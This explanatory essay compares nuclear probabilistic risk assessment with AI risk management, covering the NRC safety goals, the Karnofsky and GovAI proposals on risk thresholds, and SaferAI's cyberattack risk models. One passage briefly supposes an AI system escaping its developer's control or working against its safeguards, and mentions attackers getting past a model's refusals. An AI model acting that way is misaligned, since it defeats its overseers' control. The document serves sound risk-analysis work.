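Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if each is calculated assuming the earlier failures have happened. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood or a mistake by a shared maintenance crew, both fail about one time in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often.

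The sequence in the table already includes a correction of this kind. With grid power available, the backup cooling system had a 0.00004 chance of failing. Without grid power, some of the pumps depended on emergency generators, one of which served two reactors and could supply only one of them at a time. An analyst who used the 0.00004 figure would have estimated the risk of the whole sequence at about a quarter of its corrected value.

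Rasmussen's team knew that earlier analysts had calculated failure probabilities too small to be consistent with experience. Throughout the study, they looked for causes that could make several parts fail together, including defects from the same manufacturer and broken pieces of one machine striking another. They also counted human error, which could matter more than faulty equipment. In some circumstances, they gave an operator a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open a manual valve, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a mechanical fault would keep it closed. They acknowledged that they could not prove they had found every important accident sequence.

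The analysis was useful even to someone who distrusted its estimate of total risk. In one reactor design, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes too weak to hold it. If one valve failed, nobody would notice until the second failed too, and radioactivity could then bypass the containment building. The team calculated that testing the valves separately each month would make this accident about twenty times less likely. An operator could act on this finding without knowing how much risk was acceptable.

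### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Most readers saw only the executive summary, in which the team compared reactors with familiar dangers. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance that an accident at any of a hundred reactors would kill 1,000 people in a given year, the same as the chance that a meteorite would. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

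After complaints from Congress, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis (NRC, 1979). *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) praised the method of Rasmussen's study but sharply criticised its summary. Lewis said in a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that the group had no reason to think the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

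The summary gave accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the core-melt figure, that would mean one melt every 40 to 1,000 years among a hundred reactors. If the real uncertainty were a factor of fifty, the range would be one every 4 to 10,000 years. The central estimate is the same, but a government might reasonably build the reactors given the narrower range and hesitate given the wider one.

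The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, agreed with the Lewis Committee on most issues but not on the numerical estimates. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* gives EPRI's case that the estimates could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most, but were probably too pessimistic.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

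The accident helped restore the method's standing, because Rasmussen's team had identified dangers of this kind. In the pressurised-water design they studied, leaks from holes between half an inch and two inches wide were the largest cause of core melts, roughly seven times as important as large breaks. They had also emphasised human error. Their estimate of the total risk fitted the accident less well. At their rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, even 500 reactor-years of operation would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of producing a melt. One accident can't show that the rate was wrong, but it gave people more reason to trust the team's list of dangers than its overall figure.

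### The safety goals of 1986

In May 1979 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, recommended numerical safety goals. The official inquiries into Three Mile Island also urged the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The committee proposed the first numbers in 1980, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed a goal of fewer than 2 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant for the same output, and an upper limit of 10.

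The NRC tested a different set of goals for two years starting in 1983. During the trial, it barred its staff from using the goals in licensing and reviewed several past decisions to see whether the goals would have changed them. Most would not have changed, though this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

The final policy, adopted in August 1986, has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should not add significantly to any individual's risk of death or illness. The risk to society should be no greater than, or comparable to, that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives help the NRC judge whether plants meet these goals:

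- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Rasmussen's team had estimated an American's annual chance of dying in an accident at about 1 in 1,600. By that estimate, the first objective allows a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million a year. The 0.1% was the commissioners' choice rather than a scientific finding. They considered it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

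The choice of population also affected how strict the objectives were. In the trial version, the cancer objective covered everyone within 50 miles, which would have averaged the risk to the plant's neighbours with the risk to many people much further away. The commissioners reduced the distance to ten miles because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within that distance.

The trial version included what is now the best-known number, a limit on large-scale core melts of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, partly because analysts could estimate the chance of a melt more reliably than its effects on the public. The commissioners left this limit out of the objectives in 1986, but in 1990 they called a core-damage probability below 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". They told their staff not to impose it as a requirement because the estimates were still too uncertain.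 Campos cited the figure in 2023 as an NRC requirement for reactor designs, which makes the American system sound stricter than it is.

The 1986 policy also proposed that the chance of a "large release" of radioactivity should be below one in a million per reactor-year. The staff spent years trying to define "large release". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the two health objectives it was supposed to support, and the commissioners agreed to end the effort.

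### Using the numbers alongside judgement

The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are good enough for nuclear plants in general. Individual plants must comply with the regulations, and the agency treats compliance as evidence of adequate protection unless it learns of a new or greater danger. If the agency wants to make a plant safer than adequate protection requires, it must show that the change would substantially increase protection and would be worth the cost.

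NRC staff use the core-damage figure to help apply the first part of that test. A change that reduces the probability of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial. For example, a hypothetical modification that lowers it from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would qualify. But at a plant with the risk that Rasmussen's team calculated, 1 in 20,000, even removing the risk entirely would not meet that threshold. For smaller reductions, the staff also consider how likely the containment is to fail early, and a senior official can decide that the screening criteria do not apply. The NRC calls its general approach "risk-informed" because it combines probabilities with engineering judgement.

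One reason for this caution is that the estimates depend on the analysts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The owner first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at the newer plant, Watts Bar, as at the other, Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Plants with the same design can differ in actual risk, but a regulator who had applied a strict limit to the first estimate might have closed Watts Bar because of a modelling error.

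### How far the comparison holds for AI

Engineers estimated the risk of a core melt before a commercial reactor of the relevant type had suffered one, which supports Campos's point that risk can be estimated without a record of accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows this precedent, using event trees, fault trees and structured expert judgement borrowed from nuclear power and other industries. The team is from the nonprofit SaferAI and includes Campos.

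However, Rasmussen's team had plenty of data on the parts. Pumps and valves had failed often enough in fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants for the team to estimate their failure rates. Where records existed for a whole safety system, the team's calculations closely matched them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are so scarce that their models are hard to validate. There are data on some steps in an AI-assisted attack, such as how often criminals get into a company's network without AI, but much less on others, such as how much a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus.

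Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, emphasises that nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of dangers, all involving damage to the reactor core. AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, and experts disagree about whether some of them are real. These differences are a strong objection to publishing a single figure for an AI model's total risk, but a weaker objection to estimating the risk of one kind of harm, provided the developer states what the estimate leaves out. The nuclear goals are also incomplete, since they set no limit on land contamination or property damage.

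Karnofsky also warns that mature risk management could take decades, and the nuclear record supports this if maturity means agreement on limits and how to use them. But the first estimate took only three years, and it revealed the weakness in the paired valves long before the NRC had safety goals. An AI developer could start on limits with a trial like the one in 1983, publishing its estimates beside a provisional limit for two years while its capability thresholds continued to determine which models it released.

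Human adversaries are a more serious problem for the analogy. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its total because it could not estimate the probability convincingly. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its 1983 goals for the same reason, and a later NRC staff paper confirms that the reactor goals do not cover them. Nuclear power therefore provides no precedent for AI risk from deliberate misuse. Attackers also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. Unlike faulty equipment, they look for the weakest safeguard, and one who discovers how to get past a model's refusals can tell thousands of others. The precedent fits accidents better, including some in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, although a system that worked against its safeguards would raise the same difficulty as a human attacker.

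AI also changes much faster than reactors did. Rasmussen's team studied two plants, used them to represent a hundred, and advised against extending the results beyond about five years. They expected newer reactors to be safer, so an old risk estimate would probably be too high. AI developers replace their models within months, and a more capable model can do more damage unless the safeguards improve as quickly, so an old estimate could easily be too low. A developer would have to revise the estimate for each new model and whenever users found a way to get more capability from an existing one.

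## Two proposals from 2024 on how precise commitments should be

In 2024 an AI developer could not simply copy the nuclear industry's methods, because nobody had yet built the models that worried people most. Two papers that year gave different advice for the meantime. Holden Karnofsky argued for rough commitments that companies publish early and revise often. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wanted companies to write down how much risk they would accept, but not to base release decisions on that figure alone.

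### The case for rough commitments

Karnofsky made the fullest argument that precision is premature in his December 2024 article, which contrasted AI with nuclear power and medicines. The US drug regulator generally asks for studies of a drug's effects on health measures chosen in advance, but no comparable list of measures exists for the dangers of AI.

Even one of these dangers raised questions that nobody could answer well. To estimate the risk from chemical and biological weapons, a company would need to know which parts of the work a model could help with, for which weapons and attackers, by how much, and whether its safeguards would hold. The concern was about future models, so there were no incidents to count and no dangerous models to study. Karnofsky thought that well-grounded numbers might be unobtainable until such models existed, "at which point the risks may be significant".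 A company that waited for good numbers before making commitments would therefore have none in place when the danger arrived.

Some people concluded that AI development should wait until risk management matured, and others concluded that regulation should wait. Karnofsky thought neither was realistic, because risk management could take a long time to mature. He thought a company that didn't make vague commitments would most likely put off any risk management.

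Much of the argument depends on that last claim, a prediction about how companies would behave. Karnofsky gave no example of a company that had dropped its safety framework because critics demanded more rigour. He also compared vague commitments only with thoroughly researched ones, and did not discuss whether a company could publish a rough estimate with a wide range.

Karnofsky proposed borrowing the software industry's practice of releasing a limited product, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Google DeepMind had called its framework exploratory, and OpenAI had labelled its own "Beta". He suggested that critics pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revised their frameworks, and whether they listed open questions and eventually resolved them. He acknowledged that companies had published few revisions so far. Anthropic took nearly thirteen months to replace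 its first policy, but has since revised its policy more often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). But frequent revision can also weaken a policy, and version 3.0 dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause.

Governments can't revise laws so easily. Each amendment starts a new political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power, and new powers given to an agency may be hard to take back. Karnofsky therefore suggested three kinds of law that would leave room for change. Lawmakers could require companies to publish risk management practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, and let the companies work out the details. They could fund expert institutes that publish advice but have limited powers. Or they could clarify when people may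 sue over actual or imminent harm, and let courts judge each case.

The article discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He was defending those companies' frameworks against critics, so readers have some reason to be cautious about his judgement that nothing more rigorous was available. The GovAI paper also discloses that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company.

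### GovAI's arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues gave five reasons for a company or regulator to set a risk threshold. The examples here are invented.

- A risk threshold concerns harm itself, so a company is less likely to restrict a harmless ability or overlook a dangerous one. A model that excels at biology tests may add little danger if attackers can't get the materials they need.
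- It helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. If $10 million of extra network security would prevent two expected deaths a year, and the same money spent on screening biology questions would prevent twenty, the company should start with the screening.
- It makes a company act on its estimates. A company that estimates a risk of 0.4% and has a limit of 0.1% must respond, whereas one without a limit can file the estimate away.
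- It prevents a company from deciding afterwards that the risk was acceptable. The temptation is greatest when the company has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training the model.
- It doesn't tie regulators to particular safeguards. Companies could stay within the same limit by vetting users, filtering answers or monitoring accounts, and could switch when a better method appeared.

The last benefit also makes enforcement harder. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company has installed a required filter, but to enforce a risk limit it must examine each company's risk estimate and may have to produce its own.

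The authors thought the main objection was that risk estimates are unreliable. They pointed out that there are few past incidents to learn from, that nobody has thought of some of the dangers, and that the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who might attack and which targets are vulnerable.

A second objection is that AI is like electricity, which people use in many ways that the supplier can't foresee or prevent. Koessler and her co-authors replied that the law already deals with this problem, because courts don't hold people liable for everything their actions helped to cause. A regulator could count deaths from an attack planned with a model but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs because of the model. They thought risk thresholds were most appropriate when a single event could do great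 damage and no other company stood between the developer and the harm.

Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy in the paper is to divide an attack into stages and have different people assess each one. This makes it harder for anyone to aim for a particular overall estimate, but it doesn't help if all the assessors are biased in the same direction. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The chance of completing all five is about 3.1%. If each assessor says 40% instead, the overall estimate falls by about two-thirds, to 1.0%, even though each assessor's estimate is only a fifth too low.

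Capability thresholds create a similar temptation. According to GovAI's analysis of the 2026 policy, one justification for the rewrite was that the old version gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The incentive comes from attaching these consequences to a finding, whether or not the finding is a number.

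The remaining objection is that people disagree about how much risk is acceptable because they value lives, future generations and caution differently. The paper's answer is that companies already decide how much risk to accept, without saying so, whenever they release a model.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The GovAI authors did not want companies to stop using capability thresholds. They wanted them to derive those thresholds from a limit on risk, in steps that an invented example can illustrate:

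1. The company defines a risk threshold. It will accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance a year that its model enables a biological attack with mass casualties.
2. It builds a risk model. It estimates that someone makes a serious attempt once every two years, and that 0.1% of attempts would succeed without the model's help.
3. It works out which capability would exceed the limit. At half an attempt a year, the limit allows the success rate to rise by 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%. The company then looks for a test result that would indicate this much help, such as how much better novices perform harmless laboratory tasks when they can use the model.
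4. It chooses safeguards for models above that level. If a model would raise the success rate to 1%, the added risk would be 0.45% a year, and the safeguards would have to remove more than three-quarters of it.

From then on, the company acts mainly on the capability threshold. It tests each new model and adds the safeguards when a model crosses the threshold. It can also compare a direct estimate of the risk with the original limit, in case the capability threshold was wrong or is outdated.

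Linking a threshold to harm can loosen it as well as tighten it. Koessler and her co-authors thought companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make thresholds needlessly strict. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add that companies find it harder to justify and calibrate safeguards that they haven't tied to a specific kind of accident or attack.

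But the result is only as accurate as the risk model. If there are five serious attempts a year in the example, the acceptable rise in the success rate is only 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier figure. No test of the AI model would show which number of attempts is right. For this reason, the GovAI paper says risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company would also consider expert judgement and engineering principles such as redundancy. It could keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax if the capability was very useful or the company had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Exceeding a risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, rather than cancel the release.

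This flexibility makes sense given how poor the estimates are, but it weakens the argument that a limit prevents self-serving decisions. If every estimate is unreliable, a company can always cite unreliability to dismiss one it dislikes. A company that had published both the limit and the estimate would at least have to say that it was overriding its own limit.

Karnofsky was closer to this method than his article suggests. Six days earlier, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), he had proposed a way to choose capability thresholds, which he called tripwires. He looked for abilities that, without strong safeguards, would bring a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion in damage or a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion. The proposal gives the damage in dollars but describes the likelihood only in words. If "nontrivial" means 1% and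 "substantial" means 10%, both conditions describe at least $1 billion in expected damage. If they mean 0.1% and 50%, the figures are $100 million and $5 billion.

Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the delay to useful AI. Applying that test requires at least a rough probability of the damage, so he relied on risk estimates too. In his earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he assumed for the sake of an example that the benefits of the safeguards exceeded their costs. Unlike Karnofsky, GovAI proposed that companies state the acceptable likelihood of the damage as well as the damage itself.

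Companies may resist basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues asked participants to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Private-sector participants gave this approach an average rating of −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else.

### How much risk, and who decides

Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to decide how much harm the benefits of AI can justify. Maritime regulators faced a similar problem and adopted the ratio of benefits to deaths used in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured benefits by company revenue. The GovAI paper points out that this measure would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific discovery.

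A regulator can allow more risk where safeguards are expensive, or it can set an upper limit on risk regardless of cost and consider cost only below that limit, as in British nuclear regulation.

Uncertainty is a reason to leave a margin of safety, especially when the harm is irreversible. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would suggest. The Dutch limit on the annual probability of a nuclear accident falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

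Limits in other industries vary too widely to show how much risk from AI is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances accepts a risk of 1 in a million a year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels accepts 1 in 100 billion, making it 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and her co-authors thought that AI might therefore need its own systematic cost-benefit analysis. Ziosi and colleagues are sceptical, because cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to price. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which decision-makers test each option against many plausible futures, but consider such methods largely untested for frontier AI.

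These choices raise the question of who is entitled to make them. A company earns the revenue from releasing a model, while people who never agreed to the release bear much of the risk. The GovAI paper therefore recommends that regulators ideally set the limit, and that companies set it if regulators don't. Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, later put several options to the experts in the survey.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
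|---|---|
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts therefore disliked an arrangement close to the one GovAI would accept in the short term, in which companies go first. However, most of the people invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy specialists, so the ratings reflect experts' views on public involvement, not what the public wants. The experts gave input from academic and research institutions an average rating of 1.43, compared with 1.04 for the people most affected and 0.66 for the general public. Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave estimating risk to specialists, but a poor reason to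 let them decide how much risk other people should bear.

Karnofsky also wanted public input, because deciding which possible catastrophes justify costly safeguards is a value judgement. In practice, companies make that judgement. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* commits the developer to stop work if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the developer can't mitigate the danger. Below that level, the developer weighs the risks and benefits itself.

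### Three meanings of "premature"

The claim that numbers are premature can mean that companies shouldn't yet rely on them, that companies shouldn't yet publish them, or that governments shouldn't yet require them. The two proposals conflict less when these three meanings are considered separately.

Both sides agree that it is too early to rely on numbers alone, and the surveyed experts broadly shared that view. They supported letting risk thresholds inform decisions to release a model (1.22) but were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing any model that exceeds one (0.00). Two years after the GovAI paper, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, still found no consensus on the best methods. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they strongly favoured quantification, which they considered necessary for comparing dangers and judging how well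 safeguards work. They also noted that most current risk models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, which is rarely justified, since a model with just ten such quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

By the standard Karnofsky set in 2024, a rough estimate with a provisional limit would be a reasonable first version to release and improve, so his argument does not show that it is too early to publish numbers. Waiting also has a drawback he did not discuss. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers adopt AI, attacks carried out without it will become harder to find, which will make it harder to measure what AI adds. Some of the evidence may therefore be easier to collect before the danger arrives. They also think building a risk model is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and shows which steps an attacker would find hardest.

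Karnofsky later gave a better reason for caution about publishing. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview after he joined Anthropic, he said that revising commitments had been "very painful" because people saw changes as a betrayal. He had moved towards "vaguer commitments", which he thought would still have force because people would keep asking whether the company was meeting them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by 2026 he considered the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error, although a commenter under Karnofsky's own *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed that his position had been consistent. A company that published a provisional risk limit might also find that limit hard to change.

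But he regretted promises to pause and detailed lists of safeguards, not risk estimates. For example, he had come to think that security standards put too much weight on a lone terrorist who steals a model to build a biological weapon. Anyone with the resources to steal, retrain and run a model would probably have an easier way to build such a weapon. Building a risk model would have forced the company to compare the likelihood of different routes to disaster before it chose the standard. The GovAI paper had also warned against locking in safeguards too early. A company could follow both pieces of advice by being precise about the risk it accepts and flexible about how it stays within that limit. The first Responsible Scaling Policy was instead more precise about safeguards than about acceptable risk.

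Karnofsky's argument is strongest against numbers in law. If a legislature had fixed a limit of 0.1% in 2024, it might have struggled to change the figure when better estimates appeared. But a law that lists particular safeguards or abilities is just as hard to amend and probably goes out of date sooner. A legislature could also require companies to publish their estimates and reasoning without setting a maximum, which would fit Karnofsky's suggestion that laws set general requirements and leave the details to companies. The GovAI paper recommended only that regulators explore risk thresholds. Even in 2026, a government that wanted to set a maximum would have had no agreed figure to adopt. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) described the lack of accepted criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent problem.

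## SaferAI's quantified models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which estimates in dollars the harm from nine types of cyberattack, first without AI and then with AI at two levels of ability. These are rough first estimates of the kind that a company following Karnofsky's advice could release and then improve. The team started with cyberattacks because AI was already making them more dangerous and because the harm is easy to express in money.

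### From a scenario to a range of losses

The method has six steps, which Murray and colleagues describe in the methodology paper that accompanies the cyber models.

1. The team chooses scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Its categories allow about 560 combinations. With the help of four cybersecurity experts, it narrowed them to nine, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a state agency that steals weapons designs.
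2. It breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on the steps an attacker has to complete, which the team takes from a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. It estimates each factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, surveys and past cases, and has an expert review the result. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them. He objected to all three.
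4. It chooses a measurable sign of an AI model's ability for each factor. For this it used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws.
5. It asks experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The increase is the model's uplift.
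6. A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each factor at random from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain numerical estimates from specialists when data are scarce. Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Researchers designed this format to reduce overconfidence.

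The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts studied only one scenario, because each scenario required about 50 estimates per expert and could take up to a month of part-time work. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

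### One scenario in figures

In the scenario that the human experts studied, criminal groups of about ten people steal and lock the data of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. The team's estimate for a world without AI is a simple multiplication:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The 0.064 is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It is low because the attackers must succeed at all nine steps, even though the team estimates that they have at least a 50% chance at each one.

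Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. The team estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from how much work a group could do, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a group would need a ransom to keep its members motivated. It settled on 200, giving most weight to the first method. Choosing 400 would have doubled the total. Published figures for the average ransom payment also varied, from about $550,000 to $3.9 million across companies of all sizes.

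But the team could compare part of the result with real data. It scaled up the ten groups' ransom income to the roughly 3,000 people it thought were in this trade, and got about $600 million a year. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. The check is loose because it assumes that everyone in the trade earns about the same, but it would probably have revealed a tenfold error.

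The simulated experts also estimated each factor for criminals with unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. Multiplying their most likely values in the same way gives:

12 groups × 215 attempts a year × 0.11 × $0.915 million = about $260 million a year.

That is 2.5 times the figure without AI, and most of the increase comes from a higher chance of success. But the most likely total in the team's simulation is $103 million, almost the same as the figure without AI.

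The two results differ because the multiplication assumes that every factor takes its most likely value at once. Suppose each of the nine steps has a 60% chance of being as easy as an expert expects and a 40% chance of being harder. All nine will be as easy as expected only about 1% of the time. The simulation allows for this, so its most likely total is lower. For the same reason, comparing the simulated $103 million with the multiplied $102 million is misleading. Murray and colleagues compare the averages of two simulations, one with AI and one without, and by that measure AI increases the risk in this scenario.

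A company that published only "most likely" figures could use the same expert judgements to report either a 2.5-fold increase in risk or almost none. To be accountable, it would have to specify in advance both its risk limit and how it will calculate the risk.

### How errors compound

The uncertainty in a product depends on the uncertainty in each factor. Suppose there are four factors, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Suppose also that the errors are independent and log-normal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Some of the errors will cancel out, because all four estimates are rarely too high together. The uncertainty therefore grows with the square root of the number of factors:

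3<sup>√4</sup> = 3<sup>2</sup> = 9.

An estimate of $102 million would then range from about $11 million to $920 million. If all four errors were in the same direction, for example because the experts overrated AI in every answer, the total would be wrong by a factor of 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81.

The published ranges for the ransom scenario with AI are similarly wide. They leave out the lowest and highest 5% of simulated values.

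| | Most likely value | Range | Uncertain either way by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 | 4 to 58 | 3.9 |
| Attempts per group a year | 215 | 71 to 588 | 2.9 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% | 0.4% to 15% | 5.9 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.7 million | $0.3 million to $1.8 million | 2.6 |
| Total annual damage, including ransoms | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 14 |

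The chance of success is the most uncertain factor because it is the product of many uncertain steps. Combining the four factors with the square-root rule gives an overall uncertainty of about 14, which matches the simulated total. The range for the total is thus about as wide as expected from four independent estimates of this quality. Murray and colleagues think this range may still understate the danger, because experts find it hard to allow for very rare and very costly attacks.

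Suppose a regulator had set a limit of $300 million a year for this type of damage. The most likely total is well within the limit, but the top of the range is almost six times the limit. If the results follow a log-normal distribution with the same range, their average is about $450 million, and there is roughly a 30% chance that the true figure exceeds the limit. A company would therefore comply if the rule applied to the most likely value, but not if it applied to the average or required 95% confidence. If the rule didn't specify which measure to use, the company could pick the most favourable one after seeing the results, much as it can pick a favourable reading of the word "low".

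A company also couldn't use the $103 million directly to decide whether to release a model. The figure includes damage that criminals would cause without AI, and the team assumed that every group can use the best AI available from any developer. The team also made no allowance for safeguards, because it judged that determined attackers could get around them at the time. The company would need to estimate how much its own model adds to what criminals already have, and how many criminals its safeguards would stop.

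### Results from human and simulated experts

In the scenario both groups studied, the human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, with an increase more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by 6% or less on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. The average total simulated from the human experts' estimates was higher than three-quarters of the individual results in that simulation, because a few very high values raised the average.

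The human experts made some odd estimates. One estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also tested whether experts expressed more doubt when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it correlated the width of their ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts barely widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that an expert was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

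The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states. One reason is that the simulated experts expected unreliable AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The other is that they often gave narrower ranges that left out the baseline's extreme values, which lowers the average even if AI has changed nothing. For example, if an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. An expert who ignores the second possibility will report $1 million.

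This flaw could also have hidden some of the increase in the other seven scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, so the result for all nine mainly reflects one language model's estimates of how useful language models are to criminals.

Murray and colleagues published their estimates but recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions "at this time". Their advice supports the claim that it is too early to rely on numerical estimates. However, they think the results can already help people compare risks and decide which defences to improve first.

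### Estimating the parts or the whole

SaferAI posted a summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter questioned whether breaking the problem into parts improves the estimate. The commenter suggested describing the AI model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could then account for reactions that the risk models leave out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks become very profitable, or companies spending more on defence if their losses rise.

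The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on elicitation favours breaking a problem down. When experts consider only the total, each may also be imagining a different scenario. The commenter countered that experts who agree on every part but disagree on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that the organisers would hide this disagreement by choosing the structure themselves.

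The team conceded that the biggest drawback of its risk models was probably that they could not represent such reactions. It hoped to collect both kinds of estimate in future and use the totals to correct the detailed models, but had lacked the time and money. Comparing the two would be useful because, if the same experts' direct estimates differed from the calculated total by a factor of ten, readers would know that the structure mattered more than any single input.

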